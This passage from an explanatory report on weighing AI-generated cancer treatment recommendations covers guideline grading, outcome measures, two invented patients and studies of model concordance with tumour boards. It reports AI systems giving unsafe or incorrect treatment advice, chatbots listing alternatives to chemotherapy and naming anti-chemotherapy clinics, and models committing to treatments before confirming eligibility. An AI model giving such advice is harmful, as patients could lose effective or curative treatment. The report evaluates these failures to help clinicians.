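# Unconventional cancer treatments recommended by AI: how clinicians should weigh them

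## What counts as an unconventional AI recommendation in cancer care

An unconventional AI recommendation in cancer care is a treatment proposal from an AI system that differs from what specialists would ordinarily give a patient in the same situation. It may differ in the drug, the dose, or the order or length of treatment, or it may leave a treatment out. Doctors also depart from standard treatment without AI, for reasons that include patients' preferences, drug availability, hospital protocols and physicians' experience (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025, *CancerGUIDE*). AI recommendations are harder to assess because the same advice can come from a guideline lookup, a statistical model of trial patients or a program that composes plausible text. A clinician has to establish what the proposal departs from and what kind of system produced it before judging whether it is right.

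### How specialists set standard treatment

Standard treatment is what guidelines and ordinary specialist practice support for a patient's situation. Most of it starts in clinical trials. Phase I and II trials test what dose patients can tolerate and whether a drug shows signs of working. Phase III trials usually assign patients at random to the new treatment or the existing one, so that a difference in outcome reflects the treatment rather than who received it. Panels of specialists then review the trials and publish guidelines. Two widely used sets come from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, and the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO).

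Each recommendation carries a grade. ESMO uses a Roman numeral for the quality of the evidence, from I (large randomised trials) to V (uncontrolled studies, case reports and expert opinion), and a letter for the strength of the advice, from A (strongly recommended) to E (never recommended). In NCCN's *Biliary Tract Cancers* (2024), every recommendation is category 2A unless marked otherwise, meaning the panel agreed on it but had lower-level evidence than category 1 requires.

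A high grade does not imply a large benefit. The ESMO guideline *Biliary tract cancer* (Vogel, Bridgewater and colleagues, 2022) gives its top grade, I, A, to FOLFOX, a combination of fluorouracil, leucovorin and oxaliplatin, for bile-duct cancer that has grown after initial chemotherapy. On ESMO's separate five-point scale for the size of the benefit, FOLFOX scores 1, the lowest mark. Grading also involves judgement. The BILCAP trial of capecitabine after bile-duct surgery found no significant survival gain among all randomised patients. Among those who followed the protocol, median survival was 53 months with the drug and 36 without. The ESMO panel acknowledged the trial's limitations but still advised doctors to consider capecitabine, at grade II, A.

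Guidelines also change quickly. Benson, D'Angelica and colleagues (2025), in *Biliary Tract Cancers, version 2.2025*, describe a panel that meets at least once a year, and NCCN issued five versions of its bile-duct guideline in 2024. The first removed a three-drug combination (gemcitabine, cisplatin and albumin-bound paclitaxel) from the options for inoperable and metastatic disease. Two years earlier, the ESMO panel had described the same combination as promising enough for a phase III trial. Whether a proposal departs from guidelines therefore depends on the guideline's date as well as its publisher.

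Treatment for advanced cancer comes in successive lines. A patient stays on the first line until the cancer grows or the side effects become too much, then moves to the second. There is usually less evidence for each later line. For advanced bile-duct cancer, the ESMO sequence begins with cisplatin and gemcitabine, preferably with the immunotherapy drug durvalumab. It applies to patients with a performance status of 0 or 1 on the ECOG scale, which runs from 0 (fully active) to 5 (dead). FOLFOX comes next, or a targeted drug if the tumour has a suitable alteration. After that, the guideline includes few options for most patients, and doctors say that standard treatment is exhausted.

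The aim of treatment matters too. Curative treatment aims to eliminate the cancer, often through surgery followed by adjuvant chemotherapy, which kills cancer cells the surgeon could not see. Palliative treatment aims to lengthen life and relieve symptoms when a cure is out of reach. An ineffective drug wastes a palliative patient's time and causes side effects, but using one in place of adjuvant chemotherapy can deprive a patient of a cure.

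### Outcome measures

Overall survival is the time from a chosen starting point until death from any cause. Progression-free survival is the time from the start of treatment or randomisation until the cancer grows or the patient dies. After curative surgery, trials more often use disease-free survival, which ends when the cancer returns or the patient dies. Overall survival figures depend on the starting point. In *Deep molecular profiling of biliary tract cancer uncovers novel biological mechanisms*, Nichetti, Hoffmeister and colleagues (2026) counted overall survival from the day a board of specialists discussed the patient's tumour genetics, which gives a shorter figure than counting from diagnosis.

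The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. The disease control rate also counts patients whose tumours stay about the same size, so it can be much higher. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Promising activity reported for olaparib in advanced biliary tract cancers* (2025) summarises a phase II trial of olaparib, a drug that blocks a DNA-repair enzyme, in patients with various faults in DNA-repair genes. The disease control rate was 74.2% and the response rate was 6.5%. Some tumours grow slowly whatever the treatment, so without a comparison group clinicians can't tell how much of the disease control came from the drug. The same caution applies to the median progression-free survival of 16.7 weeks and median overall survival of 11.2 months.

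A hazard ratio is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another, so a value below 1 favours the first group. BREAKWATER, a phase III trial in metastatic colorectal cancer with the BRAF V600E mutation, compared standard regimens with chemotherapy plus two targeted drugs, encorafenib and cetuximab. AJMC's *FDA Grants Traditional Approval to Encorafenib Combination for Metastatic CRC* (2026) gives a hazard ratio of 0.53 for progression or death, meaning that patients on the new combination reached that event at about half the rate of the others. Median progression-free survival rose from 7.1 to 12.8 months and median overall survival from 15.1 to 30.3 months. The hazard ratio alone does not show these absolute gains, and neither it nor the medians measure harm. According to the trial report, *Encorafenib, Cetuximab, and mFOLFOX6 in BRAF-Mutated Colorectal Cancer*, 46.1% of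 patients on the combination had a serious adverse event during treatment, compared with 38.9% on standard care.

### What each kind of AI output amounts to

Curated knowledge systems match a patient's recorded features to rules and literature that experts have selected. IBM's Watson for Oncology is the best-known example. In effect, it applies the judgement of the people who built it to a new case. Družić (2025), in *AI in Oncology Clinical Decision Support*, writes that many early systems struggled to gain clinicians' trust or improve outcomes, and often lacked complete information about the individual patient.

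A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that is trained on text and answers in prose. It generates both its answer and its rationale from patterns learned in training, so a phrase such as "likely to respond" may not be based on any calculation for that patient. If the model answers without looking anything up, it has no information newer than its training text, so it could still propose the three-drug combination that NCCN has dropped.

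Retrieval reduces that problem by making the model search chosen documents before it answers. The American Society of Clinical Oncology and Google Cloud built an assistant that works this way. According to Družić, it answers only from the society's guidelines and links each answer to its source. Its output is an interpretation of a guideline, which a clinician can check against the source passage.

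Unell and colleagues built a system that uses a patient's notes to find a path through NCCN's decision tree for the most common type of lung cancer. Thirteen oncologists marked the proper path for 121 cases. The researchers then trained a second model to score how likely each AI answer was to be correct. It reached an average AUROC of 0.804, which means it would score a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 80% of the time. An answer counted as correct if it matched the guideline path the oncologists had marked, so the score measures concordance, or agreement between two sources of advice, and doesn't estimate how a patient will fare. Even a high score therefore cannot support a departure from the guideline.

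Models that predict whether a treatment will benefit an individual come closer to what a clinician wants to know. The ArteraAI Prostate Test combines digitised biopsy images with clinical data to estimate whether a man having radiotherapy for prostate cancer will benefit from short-term hormone treatment. Its developers used data from thousands of patients in randomised phase III trials, and Družić reports that NCCN cited the test in its prostate guideline in 2024. Randomised data help a model predict the difference a treatment will make, rather than only how a patient will do, which is what separates a predictive model from a prognostic one. A model trained only on people who received immunotherapy may identify those who live longer without showing that immunotherapy was the reason. Družić classes the lung-cancer models that predict response to immunotherapy from biopsy slides or CT scans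 as research-stage.

Simulations of tumour biology represent growth, signalling and drug effects as equations, which researchers fit to measurements from a patient's tumour. If the equations and fitted values are right, a drug that slows the simulated tumour should also slow the real one. These forecasts are hypotheses until someone has compared them with patients' outcomes.

### Five kinds of departure

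How much proof an unconventional recommendation needs depends on the existing evidence and on what the patient gives up by following it. These recommendations fall into five kinds, and a single recommendation can belong to more than one.

1. A choice the guideline leaves open. ESMO allows that radiotherapy "might be considered" in selected patients after surgery and capecitabine for bile-duct cancer, at grade III, C. An AI proposal to give it may surprise a hospital that never does, but it stays within the published advice. The clinician needs only a good reason why this patient belongs among the selected ones.

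2. A change of dose, order or duration, or an omission. ESMO finds too little evidence to recommend continuous cisplatin and gemcitabine beyond six months, so a proposal to carry on indefinitely needs data showing that the extra months of treatment achieve something worth their toxicity. For a shorter course or an omission, the proof required is that patients lose little or nothing. The usual source is a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the lighter treatment is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance.

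3. Off-label use supported by evidence from another cancer. Off-label use means prescribing an approved drug for a disease, dose or patient group outside its approval. It is not always a departure: FOLFOX has no specific licence for bile-duct cancer and is nevertheless the standard second-line treatment. Olaparib is a better example. Wang, Zheng and Chen (2025), in *The efficacy of olaparib as salvage therapy in an advanced intrahepatic cholangiocarcinoma*, note its common use in breast, ovarian, prostate and pancreatic cancers with BRCA mutations and call the evidence in bile-duct cancer inconclusive. The burden here is to show that the effect carries over from one organ to another, ideally with results from patients who have the cancer in question.

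4. A proposal that contradicts trial evidence. Modified FOLFIRINOX, a more intensive chemotherapy, did not prove superior to cisplatin and gemcitabine in advanced bile-duct cancer. An AI system that recommends it for longer survival is asking the clinician to set a trial result aside. That takes specific evidence that the result does not apply to this patient, and a plausible mechanism is not enough. Sometimes the trials themselves conflict. A Korean trial found that adding nano-liposomal irinotecan to fluorouracil delayed progression, while a later trial in Western patients found no survival benefit and more toxicity. In such a case the clinician has to ask which trial population the patient resembles.

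5. An unproven remedy. Fenbendazole, a worming drug for animals, circulates online as a cancer treatment on the strength of laboratory findings and personal stories, without controlled trials in people with cancer. There is no human benefit to extrapolate from, so the first proof has to come from research, with the safeguards of a trial. In the clinic the pressing concerns are direct harm, interactions with other drugs and the effective treatment that a patient might abandon.

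### Two invented patients

Patients A and B are invented, and they recur throughout this report.

Patient A is 61 and fully active (ECOG 0). Five weeks ago surgeons removed a stage III colon cancer that had reached two nearby lymph nodes; scans show no distant spread. The tumour carries BRAF V600E, a mutation that keeps a growth signal switched on, and it has intact mismatch repair, so its cells can still correct DNA copying errors. Standard treatment aims to cure and consists of three to six months of adjuvant chemotherapy with a fluorouracil-type drug and oxaliplatin. A general-purpose language model instead proposes encorafenib, a BRAF inhibitor.

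Patient B is 57, with an ECOG status of 1 and a bile-duct cancer that has spread to the lungs. Cells need the BRCA2 gene to repair broken DNA, and the tumour has lost both copies, one through an inherited mutation and the other through a change in the tumour itself. It has no other alteration for which the guidelines recommend a drug. The cancer shrank on cisplatin, gemcitabine and durvalumab but began to grow again after eight months. FOLFOX then controlled it for three months. A language model that searches the medical literature proposes olaparib.

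The AI proposal for A is unconventional in two ways, because it omits a standard treatment and uses a drug off-label. The American approval of February 2026 covers metastatic disease, and the approved regimen adds encorafenib and cetuximab to chemotherapy. The AI proposal keeps one of the targeted drugs, drops the chemotherapy and is meant for a patient whom surgery may already have cured. A trial for patients in A's situation also retains the chemotherapy. According to a registry entry reproduced on the website Syfrah, the trial admits people with resected BRAF V600E colon cancer and intact mismatch repair only after at least three months of adjuvant chemotherapy. The approval and the trial are indirect evidence of what the guidelines advise, so A's oncologist should check the current NCCN and ESMO colon cancer guidelines.

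B's case is less clear-cut. Under the 2022 ESMO guideline, patients with BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutations who respond to platinum chemotherapy "can be considered" for PARP inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes olaparib. Larvol, a database of biomarker evidence, gives the grade as V, B, which places the evidence at the lowest of ESMO's five levels. *Spatial immune profiling complements genomic sequencing in biliary tract cancer* describes one of the striking individual cases supporting this use, a woman with an inherited BRCA2 mutation who responded to cisplatin and gemcitabine and then to olaparib, for more than 36 months so far. B's tumour also responded to cisplatin at first, but it has since grown during treatment with oxaliplatin, another platinum drug, so B fits the ESMO wording only in part. The advice may also have changed. Vogel and Ducreux (2025), in *ESMO Clinical Practice Guideline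 interim update*, issued new recommendations on second-line targeted therapy, and B's oncologist should check the 2022 wording against them. Under that wording, olaparib for B is off-label use at the edge of what the guideline permits. It would not displace a standard anticancer treatment, because none remains; the alternatives are a clinical trial or supportive care.

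## How often AI recommendations depart from guidelines, and how often they are wrong

In studies of real patients from 2026, large language models' recommendations matched those of a guideline or a tumour board (a meeting of specialists from several disciplines who agree on a patient's treatment recommendation) in about half to 95% of cases. The range is wide because the studies differed in their patients, their models and how they counted agreement. It is harder to establish how often the AI was wrong, because advice that differs from the guideline can still be better, and few studies have judged such advice on its merits.

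### Watson for Oncology and GPT-3.5

IBM's Watson for Oncology, the curated system described earlier, reached many hospitals before its faults became public. IBM said it covered 13 cancers and was used by 230 hospitals (Advisory Board, *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals*, 2018). In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM slides that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to the slides, the problem was largely the training. IBM engineers and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained the software on a small number of "synthetic", or invented, cases (KFF Health News, *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*). The advice it learned came from a few specialists rather than from guidelines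 (Becker's Hospital Review, *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*). Morris (2018) wrote in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* that no patients were harmed.

Hospitals had mostly judged Watson by concordance, or how often its advice matched their own doctors' decisions. Because Watson was trained on the judgments of a few New York specialists, a high rate showed that a hospital's doctors practiced like those specialists and was no evidence that the advice was safe.

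General-purpose language models made a different kind of error. For a 2023 study in JAMA Oncology, researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital wrote 26 short descriptions of breast, prostate and lung cancers and asked GPT-3.5 for a treatment approach to each in four different wordings (104 prompts). According to Harvard Gazette's *Need cancer treatment advice?*, 98% of the answers included at least one treatment that agreed with NCCN guidelines, and 34% of those (about 35 of 102) also included at least one that did not.

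The researchers counted partly correct advice as non-concordant, such as surgery alone for a locally advanced breast cancer that also needs other treatment. In 12.5% of cases, the AI recommended treatments that appear nowhere in the guidelines, including some curative treatments for incurable cancers. The error rate is therefore about one in three if partly correct advice counts as an error, and one in eight if only treatments absent from the guidelines count. Neither figure applies to current models, and the prompts gave only a diagnosis, without details about the patient.

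### Agreement with guidelines and tumour boards in 2026

*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, under favourable conditions. The cases came from 30 patients at the University Hospital Brandenburg in Germany who had had surgery for pancreatic, stomach or colorectal cancer. The researchers gave the model the relevant guidelines, ran each case three times and took the majority answer. Full agreement required the same main treatment and the same details, such as the class of regimen and its duration.

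In 21 of the 30 cases, the model's recommendations fully matched the German guidelines published by the AWMF, the country's association of scientific medical societies. They differed in detail in four cases and in the main treatment in five. The hospital's tumour board also matched the guidelines in 21 cases.

The AI and the board both followed the guidelines in 17 of the 30 cases. Both departed from them in five, only the AI did in four, and only the board did in four. The AI therefore departed in five of the nine cases where the board did, but in only four of the 21 where the board followed the guidelines. Krollmann and colleagues suggest that departures often arise in complex or discretionary cases, rather than simply from model failures. That is plausible, as agreement fell from ten out of ten in stage I disease to none out of two in stage IV. But with only 30 patients the clustering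 could be chance, and the AI and the board may have recommended different treatments even when both departed from the guidelines.

The ten patients with colorectal cancer are the most similar to Patient A, and the model matched the guideline for only five of them. Many of the mismatches were over details, and seven of the nine minor deviations across the 90 individual runs were in colorectal patients. Dropping adjuvant chemotherapy, as the AI proposes for Patient A, would count as a major deviation. In one of the 30 cases, the model made a major deviation from the guideline where the board had followed it.

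Giving a model the guideline appears to help. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026) compared two Google models on 300 colorectal cancer patients in Ankara. Gemini 2.5 had the American National Cancer Institute's treatment guidance in its prompt. MedGemma, a smaller model trained on medical text, did not. Gemini's advice fully agreed with the tumour board in 81.7% of cases, compared with 57.0% or 62.3% for MedGemma, depending on a setting that controls how much its answers vary. The models also differ in size and training, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to the guidance.

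Farzaliyeva and colleagues also had two senior specialists rate the safety of each recommendation without knowing which model had produced it. The specialists judged 83.7% of Gemini's recommendations safe and the rest, about one in six, potentially risky or harmful. Safety ratings come closer to measuring error than concordance does. However, both specialists belonged to the tumour board whose decisions served as the standard, so they may have been inclined to rate recommendations that differed from the board's as unsafe.

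In a prospective, blinded study in Hyderabad, India, a tumour board and ChatGPT (GPT-4 or GPT-5) assessed the same 106 patients in parallel, and evaluators could prefer either one's recommendation. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* reports full agreement on the main clinical question in 54.7% of cases, partial agreement in 33% and complete disagreement in 12.3%. Among the partial agreements, evaluators preferred the AI's recommendation for about 21 patients (19.8% of all cases) and the board's for about 14 (13.2%). This difference could be due to chance, and it leaves out the complete disagreements, which are the cases most like an unconventional recommendation. Agreement was high on whether to aim for cure or palliation and lower on the choice of drugs.

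High agreement can mean little when researchers compare only broad categories of treatment. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave four models 107 cases of bile-duct, pancreatic and ampullary cancer (the ampulla is where the bile and pancreatic ducts open into the gut). The models had to choose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, surveillance and further tests. Their first answers agreed with the tumour board in 48.6% to 72.9% of cases. The board had chosen chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients, so always answering "chemotherapy" would have matched its choice 72% of the time, about as often as the best model did.

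*Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team*, a study of 125 patients with pancreatic tumours, reports 95.2% agreement on broad categories. However, according to the paper, the cancer's stage and whether surgeons can remove it largely determine the category. Agreement was complete in metastatic disease and 88.9% in operable disease, where there was more to decide.

All four models differed from the board in 17 of the 107 cases that Jo and colleagues studied. None of the 17 was among the 31 patients whose tumours were anatomically impossible to remove. The odds of all four differing were about five times as high when the cancer had returned or the patient was already on treatment, about seven times as high for tumours in the pancreas, and about ten times as high when the board's members agreed only weakly. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few cases.

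The same model can also answer the same case differently on another day. Jo and colleagues put each case to each model four times. Later answers differed from the first in 12.8% of comparisons for Gemini 3 Pro and 30.2% for GPT-4o. In Brandenburg, all three runs agreed in 61 of 90 combinations of case and guideline. A clinician who asks once may therefore see a departure from guidelines that the model would not repeat.

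Few of these studies measured harm directly. *The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings*, a systematic review, lists overtreatment of frail patients and occasional life-threatening recommendations among the reported failures, and describes the safety findings as conflicting.

### Consumer chatbots and alternatives to chemotherapy

Patients bring some unconventional AI recommendations to the clinic themselves. About one in four American adults use AI tools for health guidance, according to a Gallup poll cited in Health Tech World's *AI chatbots recommending chemo alternatives, study warns* (2026). In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of the Lundquist Institute at Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and his colleagues asked five popular chatbots ten questions on each of five topics, including cancer. They published the results in BMJ Open in April 2026. Two experts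 rated 49.6% of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). These figures cover all five topics, although Health Tech World applies them to cancer treatment alone.

One question was which alternative therapies work better than chemotherapy. The chatbots usually began by warning that alternatives can be harmful and may lack scientific support. They then listed some anyway, including acupuncture, herbal medicine and "cancer-fighting diets", and a few answers named clinics that oppose chemotherapy.

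The researchers designed their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, as CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains, so the error rate does not apply to ordinary clinical queries. The models were also old, and PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0 and Grok 2 among them. The audit is still a useful warning about wording. A question that presupposes something better than chemotherapy encourages the chatbot to list alternatives, so a clinician shown such an answer should ask to see what the patient typed.

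### The Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark

Studies of a few hundred patients give little detail about where models fail. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test, the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark, and reports how nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026 answered its 2,005 questions.

Most of the questions (1,586) come from NCCN guidelines. An AI-assisted program turned each guideline into a map of decisions and wrote questions about points on it. Some require the model to choose between treatments that the guideline permits. Others test whether the model notices that an essential fact is missing, such as the mutation status of a metastatic colorectal cancer, or that another part of the guideline applies to the patient. The remaining 419 come from published case reports of metastatic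 or recurrent colorectal cancer, and their "correct" answer is the treatment the patient's doctors gave.

Software with no AI component scored each answer as correct, partial or incorrect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the guideline questions, with 37.2% correct, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worst, with 15.8%. For 845 questions (42.1%), none of the nine models gave a correct answer. This was true of 35.7% of the guideline questions and 66.4% of the case reports.

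The models did worst when they had to work out which part of a guideline applied. The best score was 14.0% on questions that required moving the patient to another section of the same guideline, and 19.1% on those that required picking the right pathway at the outset. The AI proposed a drug for metastatic disease for Patient A, who had had curative surgery, which looks like this type of error.

Zhang and colleagues also counted unsafe commitments, which are answers in which a model recommended an action when it should have asked for information, or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. GPT-5.5 did this in 20.6% of guideline questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 20.9%, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the other seven models. These two models also had the strongest tendency to recommend action rather than ask for information, but they did not score higher as a result.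 The newer version of a model was not always safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23.0% and answered that it needed more evidence 155 times, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, gave that answer four times.

Consulting several models had limited benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone answered 34.2% of all the questions correctly. When the two models that best filled its gaps were added, at least one of the three was right on 50.7% of the questions, and with all nine models this rose only to 57.9%. That figure is an upper limit, because a clinician would still have to know which answer to believe when the models disagreed.

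#### How far to trust the benchmark

Of the 845 unsolved questions, which no model answered correctly, only nine were graded "incorrect" for all nine models, while 481 were graded "partial" for all nine. Zhang and colleagues reply that the partial answers were poor, with an average content score of 0.09 out of 1. But the same software produced that score, partly by counting matching words. Its scoring of the case reports is also strict, so an answer that gives capecitabine instead of fluorouracil, a closely related drug, fails the exact match.

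Two oncologists compared a sample of the software's verdicts with the answer key and agreed with 93.1% of them. They judged only whether each verdict fitted the key. All their disagreements were between "partial" and "correct". Zhang and colleagues treat this as reassuring because the oncologists endorsed every "incorrect" verdict. But whether a question counts as unsolved depends on the distinction between partial and correct, so some of the 42.1% may reflect harsh marking.

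The count of unsafe commitments also depends on the answer key. For 1,337 of the 1,586 guideline questions, the keyed answer is to ask for more information, and 920 of those questions concern points where the guideline permits two or more treatments. A model that names one of the permitted treatments without asking for more information could be marked unsafe, though a colleague might call the answer incomplete. The gap between the two decisive models and the rest is still informative because all nine were graded with the same key.

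To test the answer key, two other oncologists reviewed the answers to 80 of the unsolved questions. Both traced the answer to the guideline in 76 cases, and both called it wrong in only two. This is good evidence that the key is reliable for the guideline questions. It is little evidence for the case reports, which supplied 278 of the unsolved questions but only three of the 80 reviewed, and those three did markedly worse on both counts.

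This is because journals favour unusual cases. When a patient's doctors departed from the guideline, a model that recommends the guideline treatment gets the question wrong. The case-report questions therefore test whether a model would depart from the guideline in the same way as a particular doctor, and the benchmark contains no evidence that doing so was a good idea. The 35.7% figure for guideline questions is a better measure of how often these models fail to follow published advice. It applies to models that answered in a single exchange without searching.

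#### Newer models and search tools

*Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) tested a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, along with GPT-5.5 and three Gemini models, on 72 real breast cancer cases from a clinic in Curitiba, Brazil. Some versions of the systems could search the web and the medical literature. The best version, built on Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.594 out of 1. Each answer gained points for desirable elements and lost them for undesirable ones, and the score is the share of the available points that remained, so it does not mean that 59% of the recommendations were right.

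Search tools and greater autonomy improved some systems and made others worse. An oncologist who reviewed a top-performing system's answers still found wrong or missing recommendations, outdated claims, citation errors and overconfidence. This matters for Patient B, whose AI system also searches the literature, because access to the right papers does not ensure a sound conclusion. The score needs some caution because AI models wrote and applied the marking criteria. The model that wrote them had access to the clinic's actual decisions, so the score again partly measures agreement with the treating doctors.

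The BEACON study will provide a better comparison by testing five leading models against tumour boards on 100 invented cases under blinded conditions. It is still recruiting, according to TrialX's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations*.

### Why concordance is not correctness

Every concordance figure depends on the choice of standard, and the standard may be wrong for a particular patient. The Brandenburg tumour board departed from the guideline in nine of 30 cases. An AI that followed the guideline in those cases would count as concordant with it, but its advice would be worse than the board's if the board had good reasons to depart, such as frailty or a patient's wishes, and better if the board departed out of habit. Even when the AI and the board agree, they may both be wrong, because they could both be relying on the same outdated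 trial.

Concordance also averages over all patients, most of whom have a fairly obvious treatment, but a clinician with an unconventional recommendation is dealing with one of the exceptions. That clinician needs to know how often the AI is right when it disagrees with specialists. An AI that agrees with them in 80% of cases could be right in nearly all of the other 20% or in almost none.

### What share of departures are right

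Suppose that standard treatment is best for 90 of 100 patients and a departure from it is best for the other 10. The AI recommends the right departure for 5 of those 10 and standard treatment for the other 5. It also wrongly recommends a departure for 20 of the 90. Of its 25 recommended departures, 5 are right, or 20%.

This AI recommends standard treatment in 75 cases out of 100, about as often as in the studies above. It also gives the best advice in 75 cases, made up of 5 where it was right to depart from the standard and 70 where it was right to follow it. A doctor who always followed the guideline would have given the best advice in 90.

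In general terms, let *p* be the share of patients for whom a departure is best, *s* the share of those for whom the AI finds the right one, and *f* the share of all other patients for whom it departs wrongly. Then:

share of departures that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In the example, *p* is 0.10, *s* is 0.50 and *f* is 20/90, or about 0.22. Changing one of these at a time gives the following results per 100 patients.

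| Situation | Right departures | Wrong departures | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| AI finds all 10 patients who need a departure | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| AI departs wrongly in 5 of the other 90, not 20 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Departure is best for 30 patients, not 10 | 15 | 15.6 | 49% |
| Departure is best for 2 patients, not 10 | 1 | 21.8 | 4% |

Making the AI more restrained helps more than making it better at spotting exceptions, because the wrong departures come from the much larger group of patients who don't need one. The unsafe commitments in the benchmark therefore matter more to a clinician than the overall scores. The example is also generous to the AI, because it assumes that the AI picks the right alternative whenever it departs for one of the 10 patients who need it. If it proposed the wrong drug for the 5 patients it missed, 5 of its 30 departures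 would be right, or 17%.

Checking with a second AI model raises the share of departures that are right. If the second model had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 36% of the departures that both models proposed would be right. But real models tend to make mistakes on the same questions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, three of the open-weight models (those whose developers release them for others to run) received the same verdict as one another on about 80% of questions, so agreement between such models adds less than this calculation suggests.

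The patient's group also has a large effect on how likely the AI proposal is to be wrong. Few patients in A's situation do better without the standard adjuvant chemotherapy, so A's case is near the bottom row of the table, and the proposal is probably wrong before considering the evidence for encorafenib.

For B, who has no standard anticancer treatment left, a departure from guidelines is more likely to be the best course, although no study has measured how often it is. B's cancer has also grown during treatment, and in the study by Jo and colleagues, recurrent or on-treatment disease was one of the factors that raised the odds of all four models differing from the tumour board. B's oncologist can infer little from the AI's proposal alone about whether olaparib will work.

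## Forming an independent judgement and checking the recommendation

A clinician who consults an AI system about a patient should write down a treatment plan before reading the answer, because afterwards they can't easily tell what they would have thought without it. The plan needs only a few lines covering the intended treatment, its aim, the main reasons, and any finding that would change the clinician's mind. If the AI then proposes something else, the clinician can see how it differs from the plan and look for a reason that justifies the difference.

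Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, also favours forming hypotheses before consulting the system, but as part of a conceptual framework rather than a tested method. The written plan can also be wrong, so it is mainly useful for showing whether the clinician later changed their mind. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), doctors working without AI chose the optimal treatment in only 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%). Those were deliberately difficult cases from another field, but cases of unusual cancer are difficult too.

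### When a model contradicts a trial

Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, tested what doctors do when a model's prediction conflicts with a clinical trial. Half of the 32 participants were residents in internal medicine, and half were trainees or specialists in blood and cancer medicine. Each assessed 12 versions of the same patient, a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The versions differed in his performance status, genetic risk, and whether he had kidney or lung disease. The doctors chose between two treatments identified only as "red" and "blue".

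The researchers disclosed the information in tiers, and the doctors chose again at each one:

1. The results of a simulated randomised trial. Red always gave longer progression-free survival, with similar side effects. The screen also showed whether the trial would have admitted this patient.
2. A simulated machine-learning model's predictions of survival and side effects for this patient.
3. Whether the model's training data included similar patients, and how well the model had performed on outside data.
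4. In three scenarios only, whether the model had reproduced the trial's result in a matched group of patients from outside the trial.

In six scenarios the model predicted no survival benefit from red, which contradicted the trial. The last column of the table shows how many doctors changed treatment at the second tier, before they knew anything about the model's training or validation.

| Would the trial have admitted the patient? | Did the training data include similar patients? (disclosed later) | Side effects the model predicted | Doctors who changed treatment |
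|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Similar | 66% |
| Yes | Yes | Worse with red | 88% |
| No | Yes | Similar | 56% |
| No | Yes | Worse with red | 72% |
| No | No | Similar | 72% |
| No | No | Worse with blue | 31% |

In five of the six scenarios, most doctors switched. The exception was the scenario where the model predicted worse side effects with blue, so its two predictions favoured different treatments. When the model agreed with the trial on survival but not on side effects, between 22% and 38% switched.

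Switching was not necessarily a mistake, because the data were simulated so that neither treatment was truly better, and a good model could reasonably outweigh a trial that would have excluded the patient. The problem is that the doctors switched before they could know whether the model was good. In the fifth scenario in the table, 23 of the 32 doctors switched to blue and then learned that the model's training data contained no patients like theirs. Their confidence fell, but only three doctors changed their choice again. One doctor, interviewed afterwards, called the warning "a disclaimer and not a big deal" because the model had performed well overall.

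Information about validation may not help if doctors do not understand it. Confidence among the 32 doctors rose when the model reproduced the trial's result and fell when it did not, but 20 of them could not correctly explain what that test involved.

The participants were all under 40, and 91% were still in training. They had to pick red or blue and could not ask a colleague or request another test. The screen labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the model's predictions "Patient Level", which may have made the model seem more relevant. But the model only predicted outcomes. Hussain and colleagues cite earlier research in which direct recommendations biased decisions more than descriptions did, so a chatbot that names a drug could have a stronger influence.

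### Learning from results, and the value of experience

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors notice a bad recommendation once they see how patients fare, using an invented disease and an experimental drug. They told 105 doctors that an AI had classified 60 fictitious patients, half as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw the result after every decision.

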